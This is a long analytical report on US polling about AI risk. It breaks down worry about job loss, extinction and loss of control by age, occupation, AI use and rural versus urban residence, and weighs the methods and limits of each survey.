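Opinion may have changed over the summer, but such a change is hard to reconcile with the totals. YouGov found 71% of all adults saying "too fast" in May, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. If older people had stayed near 79%, adults under 30 would have to be above 79%. Those two groups make up about half of all adults, so a total of 64% would mean that only about half of people aged 30 to 59 said "too fast", although YouGov's figures imply that about 70% of them did in May. The alternative is that older people became much less worried about speed during a summer of alarming news.

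The difference probably comes from who took part. YouGov uses volunteers, who may differ from other people their age, while AP-NORC recruits at random. Careless clicking doesn't explain the difference, because almost none of YouGov's young respondents chose "too slowly", and many would have if they were answering at random.

An earlier Fox News poll, which sampled from a national voter file, supports AP-NORC's finding. Balara reported that in December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to favor careful development over moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. The mention of China may have especially influenced older voters. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 87% of older voters put keeping powerful AI from America's enemies ahead of developers' freedom to innovate, compared with 54% of voters under 35. On balance, younger adults are probably somewhat more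 worried about the pace of AI development, but this is much less certain than their greater expectation of harm.

### Extinction and loss of control

In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. The poll had 1,000 respondents, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. A much larger YouGov survey earlier that month also found younger people more concerned. The later poll improved on it by asking how likely the outcome was before asking about concern, and by letting people call it impossible.

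The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll only loosely covers the other part of catastrophe, permanent loss of human control. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of more powerful AI systems and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. Among voters under 35, 77% agreed, compared with 89% of those 65 and over.

This does not show that the age pattern has reversed since 2023. The statement combines a belief about risk with a demand on Congress, so someone who fears AI but distrusts Congress may not know how to answer. Young voters were about twice as likely as the oldest to be unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, the 12-point gap shrinks to 6 points, which could be due to chance. The doubts about the institute's young respondents apply here too. Young adults may still be more afraid of extinction, as they were in 2023,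 but the 2026 evidence is too weak to be confident.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center did not ask about extinction, so its large age gap is evidence only about general unease.

### Age, cohort and period effects

A difference between young and old can have three kinds of cause. An age effect comes from a person's stage of life. If people fear extinction when young and calm down later, today's young adults will calm down too. A cohort effect comes from when people were born and stays with them, so a generation that grew up worried would remain worried in old age. A period effect comes from events at a particular time, such as a year of alarming news, and may affect everyone.

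Repeated surveys can't fully separate the three, because a person's age plus their year of birth always equals the year of the survey. Suppose worry rises by one point a year among people of every age. That could be a period effect. But the figures would be the same with no period effect if people became one point more worried with each year of age, and those born each year were one point more worried than those born the year before. Distinguishing these explanations requires an assumption from outside the data, such as that growing older has no effect. Interviewing the same people repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, since each person gets a year older with every calendar year.

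Sudden changes are easier to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023, unease in Pew Research Center's surveys rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. Aging and births are too gradual to cause that, so it must have been mostly a period effect.

The rise among young adults since 2024 isn't mainly the result of a new generation reaching adulthood either. Of the twelve birth years that made up the 18-to-29 group in 2026, only two were too young for the survey in 2024. If the other ten had stayed at 39% and every newcomer had been mainly concerned about AI, the total would have reached only 49%, not the 55% that Pew found. Unless the people who turned 30 in the meantime had unusual views, many young adults must have changed their minds. Something in those two years affected them more than it affected older adults. Nobody can yet tell whether the effect will last as they get older.

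### Explanations for young people's worry

The job market is the best-supported explanation for the recent rise in general unease. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose by 12 points in Pew's surveys, to 73%. The increase was 8 points among people aged 30 to 49, 5 among those 65 and over, and 3 among those aged 50 to 64. Changes in unease followed the same order, with a rise of 16 points among the youngest and 4 among those aged 30 to 49, no change among the oldest, and a fall of 9 among those aged 50 to 64. Four groups are too few to prove a connection, and something else could have caused both trends. But other polls also find young people especially pessimistic about work. In March, 81% of Generation Z respondents told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would reduce job opportunities, compared with 66% of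 baby boomers.

Worry about losing a job shows a different pattern. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey implies that, among people who were working, 48% of those aged 30 to 49 worried about losing their job or hours to AI, compared with 33% of those under 30. These figures exclude people looking for a first job, who may worry instead that nobody will hire them. YouGov asked more broadly about jobs that people and their families depend on, and found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat worried, compared with 51% of all adults.

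Environmental concern may also contribute to young people's unease about AI. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* found that people aged 18 to 24 were more likely both to call AI a risk and to name climate change as the country's most important health issue. It suggests that the two are linked, which is a guess, but the Annenberg figures are consistent with it. Across 13 areas of life, the youngest and oldest groups differed most on the environment, where 67% of the youngest and 35% of the oldest expected harm.

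Heavier use of AI is a poor explanation for general unease. Young voters use AI far more than voters 65 and over, but frequent users are less negative about it. In the Annenberg summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. The heaviest users were aged 30 to 49, not the youngest adults. Use might matter more for fear of catastrophe, because in YouGov's 2023 poll 63% of frequent users feared that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. But if frequent users were mostly young, their age could have produced that difference. Comparing users and non-users of the same age would help show whether it did.

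Young people might also worry more because they distrust the institutions in charge of AI. They don't seem to distrust AI companies in particular, since Balara reported that younger voters preferred to let the tech industry monitor its own products, while those 65 and over preferred Congress. Distrust of the government fits the polling somewhat better. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Generation Z opposed letting the military use AI to select targets by 69% to 24%, and 58% opposed military surveillance with AI, compared with 36% of baby boomers. But people can oppose these particular uses without thinking that the government would fail to prevent a catastrophe.

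Young people may worry more because they have longer to live, but the evidence for this is only indirect. If this explanation is right, young people should be more concerned than older people who think extinction is equally likely. YouGov's 2023 poll is consistent with that, since young and old differed more in how concerned they were about human extinction than in how likely they thought it was. But the same reasoning predicts that young people should worry more about nuclear war, and YouGov found no age gap in concern about nuclear weapons or world war. Perhaps people who grew up during the Cold War still fear nuclear weapons, and this cohort effect hides the effect of age. Older people may also fear for their grandchildren.

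Young adults' general pessimism about humanity's future is the explanation that best fits the 2023 results. 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the human race ending from any cause, compared with 29% of those 65 and over. That gap is about as wide as the one for AI, and YouGov found similar gaps for asteroids, alien invasion and a global inability to have children. Most of young people's extra worry about AI may therefore not have been specific to AI.

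Careless answers could produce part of this pattern. If more young respondents clicked at random, they would seem unusually afraid of things that most people dismiss, such as aliens. Random clicking would also hide any extra fear they had of nuclear war, which most people already fear. But it could not alone bring concern about AI to 60%, so many young adults must have been truly concerned.

Pessimism explains less in 2026. Young people were the most likely, or close to the most likely, to expect harm from AI in all 13 areas that the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about. But in YouGov's May poll, 33% of them were optimistic about AI's long-term effects, more than in any other age group. Forty-five percent of them thought AI would probably create economic gains for everyone, compared with less than a third of people 45 and older.

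## Occupation and use of AI

Occupation predicts whether people expect AI to take their job, but little evidence suggests that it predicts fear of catastrophe. Pollsters have hardly studied the question, and no published American poll compares concern about extinction or loss of control among, say, nurses, electricians and accountants. The nearest evidence comes from workers' views of AI's effect on society, a poll that singled out people who had worked in technology, and surveys of AI researchers.

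### Who expects AI to take their job

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. The polling organization More in Common recruited about 2,000 people in each country, with quotas for traits such as age, gender, education and region. Among white-collar workers, 40% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. The white-collar group consists of professionals, managers, clerks, sales staff and farm owners.

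Some of that gap is a composition effect. The survey reached Indians online, so its Indian sample was unusually educated and urban, and 84% of the workers in it were white-collar, compared with 65% to 71% elsewhere. If each country contributed similar numbers of workers, Indians made up about 29% of the white-collar group but only 15% of the manual and service group. If Indian workers were 30 points more likely than the others to expect replacement, that would account for about 4 points of the 12-point gap. Accounting for all of it would take a difference of about 80 points, which is not plausible.

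The 40% figure comes from a question about how likely replacement was, although people often describe these workers as fearing it. Many who expected AI to replace them were not gloomy about it. About half of those who valued their job mainly for its purpose, its company or its status expected AI to have a positive effect on the number of jobs in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for pay and benefits.

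Two American surveys from early 2026 asked workers whether they worried about AI's effect on their jobs. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found 30% of employed adults concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. A cut in hours is a milder threat than obsolescence, which probably explains much of the difference. Neither figure shows which occupations are most worried, but the Annenberg survey found a wide party gap, with 50% of employed Democrats worried compared with 32% of employed Republicans. Some of that gap could be due to occupation, if Democrats are more likely to work in offices. But it is wider than the gap Jacobs found between white-collar and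 manual workers, so politics may influence even how people see their own jobs.

Google DeepMind, an AI company, supported the survey, and Jacobs works both there and at the University of Oxford. More in Common collected the answers, and the finding that many office workers expect to lose their jobs to AI does not obviously serve an AI company's interests. A sponsor can also influence which questions a survey includes. The survey had no question about extinction or loss of control, although a study of why people work would have little reason to include one.

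### Whether workers expect AI to harm society

Jacobs built separate indices of personal and societal threat. The personal index averages workers' answers to four questions: how likely AI is to replace their job, how likely it is to change their job significantly, and how it will affect the quality and the number of jobs in their industry. The societal index averages five answers about AI's effect on the quality and the number of jobs nationwide, the economy, national politics and the country in general. British and American workers thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, while Danish and Indian workers thought the reverse. The societal index measures general unease rather than concern about catastrophe, since someone who expected mass unemployment but no danger to human life would score high on it.

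The most useful comparison by occupation uses one item from the societal index: how people expect AI to affect their country's politics. White-collar workers were no more or less pessimistic than manual and service workers, after adjusting for country, age, gender, education, income, part-time work and how likely they thought AI was to replace them. The analysis covered 6,487 people, enough to detect a tiny difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. A seven-country study, covered in a later section, also found no difference by occupation.

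People in high-income households were about a fifth of a standard deviation less pessimistic about AI's political effects than people in low-income ones. Those who worked mainly for pay were a quarter of a standard deviation more pessimistic than those who worked mainly for other reasons, so why people work predicted their views better than the broad kind of work they do.

Workers who thought AI was likely to replace them were less pessimistic about its effect on politics. This was true in seven of nine occupational groups, including managers, professionals and tradespeople. Among clerical workers and skilled farm workers, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Perhaps people who think AI can do their job also think it can do a lot of good. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs across their industry were much more pessimistic about its effect on politics, but Jacobs cautions that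 some of this link may come from asking both questions on the same positive-to-negative scale.

These results are a reason not to use worry about jobs as a measure of concern about catastrophe. If expecting to lose one's job isn't linked even to pessimism about politics, it is a poor guide to who fears extinction. But pessimism about politics is very different from fear of extinction, and asking about extinction directly could show a different pattern.

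### People who have worked in technology

In early 2026, YouGov asked people whether they were concerned about "a technology" causing human extinction, without naming AI. Among those who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, compared with 41% of all adults. But people respond more strongly to a named danger. A month later, 45% of adults told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity, even though anyone concerned about AI should also be concerned about "a technology". Similarly, in YouGov's 2023 polling, more people were concerned about AI ending humanity (46%) than about humanity ending at all (43%). Technology workers might be more concerned than other people about AI in particular, and the question about "a technology" would not show it.

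The sample of people who had worked in technology was also small. According to YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 5% of respondents worked in the industry and another 11% had worked in it before. That is roughly 350 people, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The poll can rule out a difference of much more than 10 points between them and everyone else, but not a smaller one. For the hundred or so who still worked in the industry, the margin would be about 13 points. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as the technology industry, so the group may include salespeople and call-center staff as well as programmers.

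People who have worked in technology seem to have firmer opinions. About 6% of them were unsure whether they were concerned that technology will end humanity, compared with 14% of all adults. Among people who gave an opinion, the two groups were almost equally concerned, at 46% and 48%. Technology workers were somewhat more likely to think that a technology would surpass human intelligence or already had, by 74% to 65%.

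### AI specialists

AI specialists are the only occupational group that researchers have surveyed in detail. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), a study from RWTH Aachen University in Germany, compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short scenarios about what AI might do, from creating many jobs to considering humans a threat. They rated how likely, risky and beneficial each scenario was, and how good or bad it was overall.

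Experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. In their overall judgments, experts also gave less weight to risk relative to benefit. The groups agreed fairly well about medical diagnosis and criminal uses of AI, but less about letting AI decide legal cases or make political decisions.

This is good evidence that the experts were less uneasy about AI in general, but much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, so only about 25 judged any particular one, including the scenario in which AI considers humans a threat. Averages across all 71 also give scenarios about hiring and art as much weight as those about dangers to human life.

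*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a newer and far larger survey, found less disagreement between researchers and the public. It compared some of the answers from more than 4,000 AI researchers with existing surveys of the public. Researchers expected more benefits, as in the German study, but they assessed and ranked the risks in much the same way as the public. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected the two groups to differ markedly.

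O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, and only 3% named an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The question allowed one answer, so it measured what researchers put first. Someone who gave extinction a 5% chance but saw AI spreading misinformation every day could easily name misinformation. Responsible AI UK's article about the survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, therefore goes too far in answering no.

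Many researchers do think a catastrophe is about that likely. In a 2023 survey cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median AI researcher put the probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Both surveys predate the warnings of summer 2026, so neither can show how recent events have affected specialists.

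Individual specialists disagree enormously about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. The profession's average estimate may depend on who enters the field, since people who think AI is likely to kill everyone have a reason either to choose another career or to join the field to prevent that.

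### Using AI and fearing it

Occupation and use of AI overlap, because office workers have more opportunity to use it. A February 2026 Pew Research Center survey found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that in November 2025, 74% of people with a bachelor's degree used AI at work at least occasionally, compared with 38% of those with no more than a high school education. Experience with the tools might partly explain why white-collar workers are more likely to expect replacement. Jacobs found that workers in India who used AI on the job saw it as a greater threat to that job but a smaller threat to society.

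The evidence that AI users are more afraid of extinction than non-users comes from a single YouGov poll, taken April 7–11, 2023. Later surveys of general unease about AI found that users were less uneasy than non-users.

| Interviews | Source | Answer | Frequent users | Never-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 63% | 37% |
| November 2025 | NORC | AI will make society worse | 31% | 65% |
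| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI will be bad for the country | 29% | 54% |

NORC defined frequent users as people who used AI daily in their personal lives, while YouGov counted those who used it "somewhat or very often". The results in the table could all be right, since someone can enjoy a tool, expect it to improve society and still worry about a small chance of disaster. They could also reflect a change between 2023 and 2026 in who uses AI. This remains unsettled because no published 2026 poll breaks down concern about extinction by AI use.

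Age explains only part of the 26-point gap in concern that YouGov found between frequent users and never-users in 2023. It could explain the whole gap only if nearly every frequent user had been under 30 (60% concerned) and nearly every never-user 65 or over (30%). A more realistic guess is that half of frequent users were under 30 and 5% were 65 or over, while 12% of never-users were under 30 and 30% were 65 or over. Concern among people aged 30 to 64 must have been about 47% to give the national total. If use itself made no difference, 53% of frequent users and 44% of never-users would then have been concerned, a gap of 9 points, or about a third of the actual one. However, the sample of 1,000 may have included few frequent users, so the true gap could have been well below 26 points.

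Attention to AI probably explains much of the rest. At the time, ChatGPT was less than five months old, and technology leaders had just published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. People who often used AI were likely to have heard such warnings. They also had firmer opinions. YouGov found them at least as likely as other Americans to support a pause, more likely to oppose one, and much less likely to be unsure. Never-users were less concerned about AI but just as concerned about nuclear weapons, which everybody has heard of, as one would expect if many of them hadn't thought about AI.

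If attention caused the gap, the gap should have narrowed as AI became familiar. Gottfried and colleagues report that about half of adults had heard a lot about AI by February 2026, up from 26% in 2022. Frequent use is no longer unusual either. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll from early April, 39% of adults used AI tools at least weekly and 31% never did.

Using AI is unlikely to be a strong cause of worry about it. If going from never using AI to using it often raised concern about extinction by 26 points, and a quarter of adults made that change between 2023 and 2026, national concern would have risen by 6 or 7 points. But concern was almost the same in April 2026 as in April 2023. Something else could have pushed it down over the same period, but nothing in the polling suggests that using AI makes people afraid of it.

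It is also unclear whether using AI makes people more optimistic, because people who dislike AI may avoid it. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people who don't use chatbots why, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, and many others cited privacy or inaccurate answers. NORC found that between August and November 2025, the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 42% to 38%, while the share expecting AI to make society worse rose from 51% to 54%. Both changes are small enough that they could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that using AI was making people more optimistic.

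Age cannot explain why users are more optimistic, because younger adults both use AI more and expect more harm from it. Among people of the same age, users and non-users therefore probably differ even more in general unease than the table shows. Young people who are well informed about AI do not necessarily support the warnings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters a year earlier.

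## Rural and urban residents, compared like for like

Rural Americans expect less benefit from AI than city residents do, but it isn't clear that they worry about it more. The few results on AI catastrophe that are broken down by place don't show that rural people fear it more.

In a September 2025 poll by the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC), 15% of rural residents thought AI would do more to help society than to hurt it, compared with 25% of urban residents. The gap was about as wide for the economy (16% and 26%) and for people's own lives (15% and 27%), and narrower for the environment (14% and 21%). AP-NORC (2025) interviewed 3,154 adults for the poll, with a margin of error of 2.4 points. If 600 were rural and 900 urban, a gap of more than about 5.5 points would be unlikely to arise by chance, so all four differences are probably real. People who don't expect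 AI to help don't necessarily expect it to do harm. About two in five adults thought it would do more to hurt society, so many must have expected neither.

The evidence on worry is weaker. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that the share of rural voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose 10 points in two years, compared with 7 points among all voters. It also rose 10 points among suburban voters, which implies little or no rise in cities. If each poll included about 250 rural voters, a change of up to 11 points could be due to chance. Balara gives the changes but not the share of each group that was worried, so rural voters may only have been catching up with urban ones.

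Two polls by Rasmussen Reports give figures for urban, suburban and rural voters. The first, *72% of Voters Are Concerned* (2025), was conducted with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, and surveyed 1,067 likely voters in late April and early May 2025. The second, *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, was conducted with StoppingSocialism.com, an anti-socialist website, and surveyed 1,496 likely voters under 40 that fall.

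| Source | Respondents | Answer | Urban | Suburban | Rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Adults | AI will do more to help society | 25% | not given | 15% |
| Rasmussen Reports, with Heartland | Likely voters | Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 71% | 75% | 67% |
| Rasmussen Reports, with Heartland | Likely voters | AI will do more to control individuals than to empower them | 41% | 41% | 48% |
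| Rasmussen Reports, with StoppingSocialism.com | Likely voters under 40 | Let an advanced AI system control most public policy | 48% | 36% | 33% |
| Rasmussen Reports, with StoppingSocialism.com | Likely voters under 40 | Let an advanced AI system control the world's largest militaries | 42% | 31% | 27% |

In the Heartland poll, rural voters were slightly less concerned about AI than urban voters but more likely to expect it to control people. The poll included 213 rural and 331 urban voters, so gaps under about 10 points, including both of these, could easily be due to chance. The under-40 poll was larger, and its 15-point gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

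Both partners have political reasons to ask about control, and the wording of the under-40 poll is far from neutral. Its public policy question begins with the statement that many Americans are unhappy with their politicians, which encourages people to support replacing them. But respondents everywhere read the same wording, so it is more likely to have raised support overall than to have created the difference between places.

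### Local data centers

Data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI, give rural residents a reason for unease unrelated to catastrophe. The United States has more than 3,000 in operation and more than 1,500 in development, according to Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026). *Rural Americans are Concerned About the Impact of Data Centers* (White, Low and colleagues, 2026) cites Pew figures showing that only 13% of existing centers are in rural areas, compared with 67% of planned ones. A modern AI facility needs 500 to 800 acres, often farmland, and employs few local people once construction ends.

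In February 2026 White and colleagues asked about 1,000 adults how worried they were about several effects of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. Among rural residents, 58% chose 6 or 7 for the impact of new data centers on electricity costs, compared with 50% of suburban and 47% of urban residents. Average worry about water use did not differ significantly by place. The comparison doesn't adjust for age, education or politics. College graduates were also overrepresented, making up 44% of the online sample but 36% of the population.

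Opposition to nearby data centers is common in both urban and rural areas. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* describes an August survey of 2,045 registered voters for Heatmap Pro, in which 75% were opposed, with resistance among both urban and rural residents. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 80% of Democrats, who are concentrated in and around cities, opposed a center near them, compared with 63% of all voters.

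National estimates of this opposition vary mainly because some pollsters offer a neutral answer. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported a Gallup poll in which seven in ten were opposed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center had found 49% opposed, 21% in favor and 30% neutral that spring. Among its respondents who took a side, 70% were also opposed.

People mostly oppose data centers for local reasons. Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* reports that at least half of the opponents in a Gallup survey cited the use of resources such as water, energy and farmland. Others mentioned property values, traffic, utility bills or noise. Someone can object to data centers for these reasons and still think AI itself is harmless. Nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing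 advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, but only 29% would support a data center within 10 miles of their home, Political Wire reported.

### Few expected benefits

Rural residents also have less reason to expect AI to benefit them. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that more than half of rural workers had never used AI for work, compared with 31% of urban workers. It also found that 34% of rural respondents expected more opportunities to advance in their careers over the next five years, compared with 54% of urban respondents. That question didn't mention AI, so rural residents' low expectations of AI may partly reflect pessimism about work in general.

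Microsoft's data show a similar divide. Among working-age people, 16.2% of rural residents use AI, compared with nearly a third in large urban areas, according to Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026). More than half of urban respondents thought AI was likely to act in the public interest, compared with fewer than 40% of rural respondents. Microsoft sells AI and would gain from wider use, but its president, Brad Smith, conceded that the products were part of the problem.

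All of the top 15 counties for AI use have a college or university, and the highest-ranked are not big cities. In Williamsburg, Virginia, which ranks first, nearly three-quarters of residents use AI. This suggests that who lives in a place matters at least as much as how urban it is.

### Loss of control and extinction

Most published figures on extinction can't be split between rural and urban residents. YouGov's tables divide respondents by region, which groups Chicago with rural Iowa. The Argument's poll, in which 27% of voters called extinction likely, has full crosstabs, but Jain notes that only the magazine's paying subscribers can see them.

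In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 American adults how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI. One was superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humans at everything and gains the power to shape civilization, potentially in harmful ways. Half of the participants also read a longer description, which warned that such an AI could end all life on Earth. *Study Report*, by Travis M., found no notable correlation between concern about superintelligence and how urban or rural a participant's area was.

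That rules out only a large difference, because the study left out correlations of 0.15 or weaker. If half the participants were concerned and half lived in rural areas, a correlation of 0.15 would mean a gap of 15 percentage points, so a 10-point gap could have gone unreported.

The Rasmussen poll of voters under 40 may also be relevant to fear of catastrophe, because giving AI control of governments and armies is one way people could permanently lose control of society. Rural voters were less willing to hand over that control, perhaps because they were more afraid of the result. But they may just expect AI to govern badly, or prefer human politicians on principle. The poll doesn't separate these reasons, and a question about extinction would be a better test of fear of catastrophe.

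### A different place or different people?

Rural and urban residents differ in age, education, religion, race and politics, any of which could affect their views of AI. A Kitagawa decomposition splits a gap between two populations into a composition effect, which comes from their different mixes of people, and a rate effect, which comes from different views among people with the same characteristics.

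The figures below are invented. They give the share of people uneasy about AI in each of two age groups, for a rural and an urban population.

| Age group (invented numbers) | Share of rural adults | Uneasy, rural | Share of urban adults | Uneasy, urban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 40% | 45% | 60% | 40% |
| 50 and over | 60% | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| All adults | 100% | 60% | 100% | 48% |

The overall gap is 12 points. For the composition effect, take the rural share of each age group minus its urban share, multiply by the group's average unease across the two places, and add up the results:

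(0.40 − 0.60) × 42.5 + (0.60 − 0.40) × 65 = 4.5 points.

For the rate effect, take the difference in unease within each age group and multiply by the group's average share of the two populations:

(45 − 40) × 0.50 + (70 − 60) × 0.50 = 7.5 points.

The two parts add up to 12 points. In this example, rural people would still be 7.5 points more uneasy than urban people if both places had the same mix of ages. The composition effect is 4 points using urban levels of unease and 5 using rural levels, and the calculation averages them because there is no reason to prefer either place as the standard.

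The remaining 7.5 points may not be caused by rural life. Rural people may also be more religious or less educated than urban people of the same age, and a decomposition by age alone would count those differences in the rate effect.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what explains some of the real gaps. In the under-40 poll, 33% of white voters would let AI control most public policy, compared with about 54% of everyone else. If 80% of the young rural voters and 50% of the young urban ones were white, race would account for about 6 of the 15 points between them, and something else would have to explain the other 9.

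Rural residents' low expectations of AI are unlikely to come from voting Republican. EPIC found that 23% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats expected AI to do them personally more harm than good. If the share of Republicans is 20 points higher in rural areas than in urban ones, and the share of Democrats 20 points lower, party differences should make the share of people expecting personal harm about 1.4 points lower in rural areas.

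Differences in AI use could explain more of the rural-urban gap. In NORC's November 2025 survey, people who never used AI were 34 points more likely than frequent users to think it would make society worse. Microsoft's figures put AI use about 17 points lower in rural areas than in urban ones. If that difference came entirely from rural areas having more people who never use AI and fewer frequent users, rural residents would be about 6 points more likely to think AI would make society worse. But people who dislike AI may avoid it, so adjusting for use as if it were a background trait like age could remove part of the difference in attitudes that the comparison is meant to measure.

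### Studies that hold several traits constant

A decomposition with many traits soon leaves too few people in each group to compare. Six traits with three categories each make 729 groups, and most polls have fewer rural respondents than that. Researchers therefore usually use regression, which estimates how much each trait matters when the others stay the same.

The largest such study found no sign that rural residents were more alarmed. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, analyzed answers that 5,255 adults gave to Pew in August 2024. They used latent class analysis, which assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups and that, within each group, a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answers to the others. A computer searches for the groups that make the actual answers most probable.

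Rafe and colleagues settled on four groups:

- **Concerned Pragmatists**, 42.8% of adults, were mostly "very concerned" about six specific problems, including job loss and misuse of personal information.
- **Extreme Alarm**, 29.1%, were mostly "extremely concerned" about all six.
- **Moderate Skeptics**, 17.5%, were mostly "somewhat concerned".
- **AI Ambivalent**, 10.6%, had mixed views and were the most excited about AI.

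Rural residents had 13% lower odds than urban and suburban residents of being in the Extreme Alarm group rather than the Concerned Pragmatists, after controlling for age, gender, education, politics, income, race and region. The 95% confidence interval runs from 29% lower to 7% higher. Even 7% higher odds would raise the share in Extreme Alarm, among people in either the Extreme Alarm or Concerned Pragmatist group, by less than 2 percentage points.

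Despite its name, the Extreme Alarm group is not directly connected with catastrophe, because none of the questions concerned extinction or loss of control. Some people may also be in the group partly because they tend to choose the strongest answer. The method assumes that answers to different questions are unrelated within a group, but they were related for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to questions that share an answer scale, and a tendency to choose the strongest answer would also show up in those questions.

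The Clearer Thinking study gives a similar result for a broader range of worries. Travis M. averaged each person's 16 answers and used 12 traits to predict that average, including age, income, politics and how rural their area was. Only being a woman and being spiritual had effects that were both statistically significant and more than negligible. Together, the 12 traits explained 8% of the variance in concern. That figure is probably too high, because among 403 people, 12 traits unrelated to concern would explain about 3% of the variance by chance. The usual correction lowers it to about 5%.

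Gender is the most consistent predictor. Rafe and colleagues found that men's odds of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists were about twice women's. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 adults in May 2024 about eight possible outcomes of AI, from faked photos and audio in elections to conscious robots. On a seven-point scale, women were about a quarter of a point more concerned than otherwise similar men. In the Heartland poll, 41% of men and 26% of women thought AI would do more to empower individuals than to control them, a wider gap than any between town and country. But gender explains almost none of the difference between places, because the proportion of women is about the same in each.

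**Religion** could contribute to those differences, since rural Americans are more religious on average, but its effect is less consistent. Palm and colleagues found that the most religious people were about half a point more concerned than the least religious. In the Clearer Thinking regression, spirituality predicted overall concern, but religiosity did not. Spirituality was also the only trait notably correlated with concern about superintelligence. Business Insider reported that a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll found evangelical Christians among the most worried about AI's threat to humanity. In the Heartland poll, however, 69% of evangelicals and 71% of atheists were concerned about AI.

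The under-40 poll found the opposite. Among young voters who called religion very important, 54% would let AI control most public policy, compared with 22% of those who called it not at all important. There is no obvious reason for devout people to favor this more, so some of these respondents may have agreed with whatever the pollster proposed. If such people were more common in the urban sample, they could also explain part of the gap between urban and rural voters.

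**Education** is related more to hopes for AI than to worry about it. Palm and colleagues found that better-educated people were more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks, but they were not significantly less concerned about the eight outcomes. Neither of the other two studies found a clear link between education and concern. Rural areas have fewer college graduates, so education may help explain why their residents expect little from AI without being noticeably more worried.

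Attitudes mattered more consistently than most background traits. In the study by Palm and colleagues, people were less concerned if they thought science solves problems, wanted Silicon Valley left free to innovate, or had used tools such as ChatGPT. The study didn't include place, so it can't show whether rural residents would still expect less from AI than urban residents with the same attitudes.

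### How 8% fits with a clear party gap

By September 2026, liberals were 17 points more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity. In one study, a dozen traits, including politics, explained only 8% of the variance, meaning they predicted individuals' answers poorly. Both findings can be true because groups can differ clearly even when most individuals are hard to predict.

For a yes-or-no answer and two groups of equal size, the share of variance that group membership explains is

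(gap ÷ 2)² ÷ [p × (1 − p)],

where *p* is the overall share answering yes. With 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned, *p* is 0.525 and the gap is 0.17, so ideology explains only about 3% of the variance. Even the 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans who called AI's risks very serious explains only about 6%. The 10-point difference that EPIC found between rural and urban residents would explain less than 2%, so it could be real and still barely register in a study like Clearer Thinking's.

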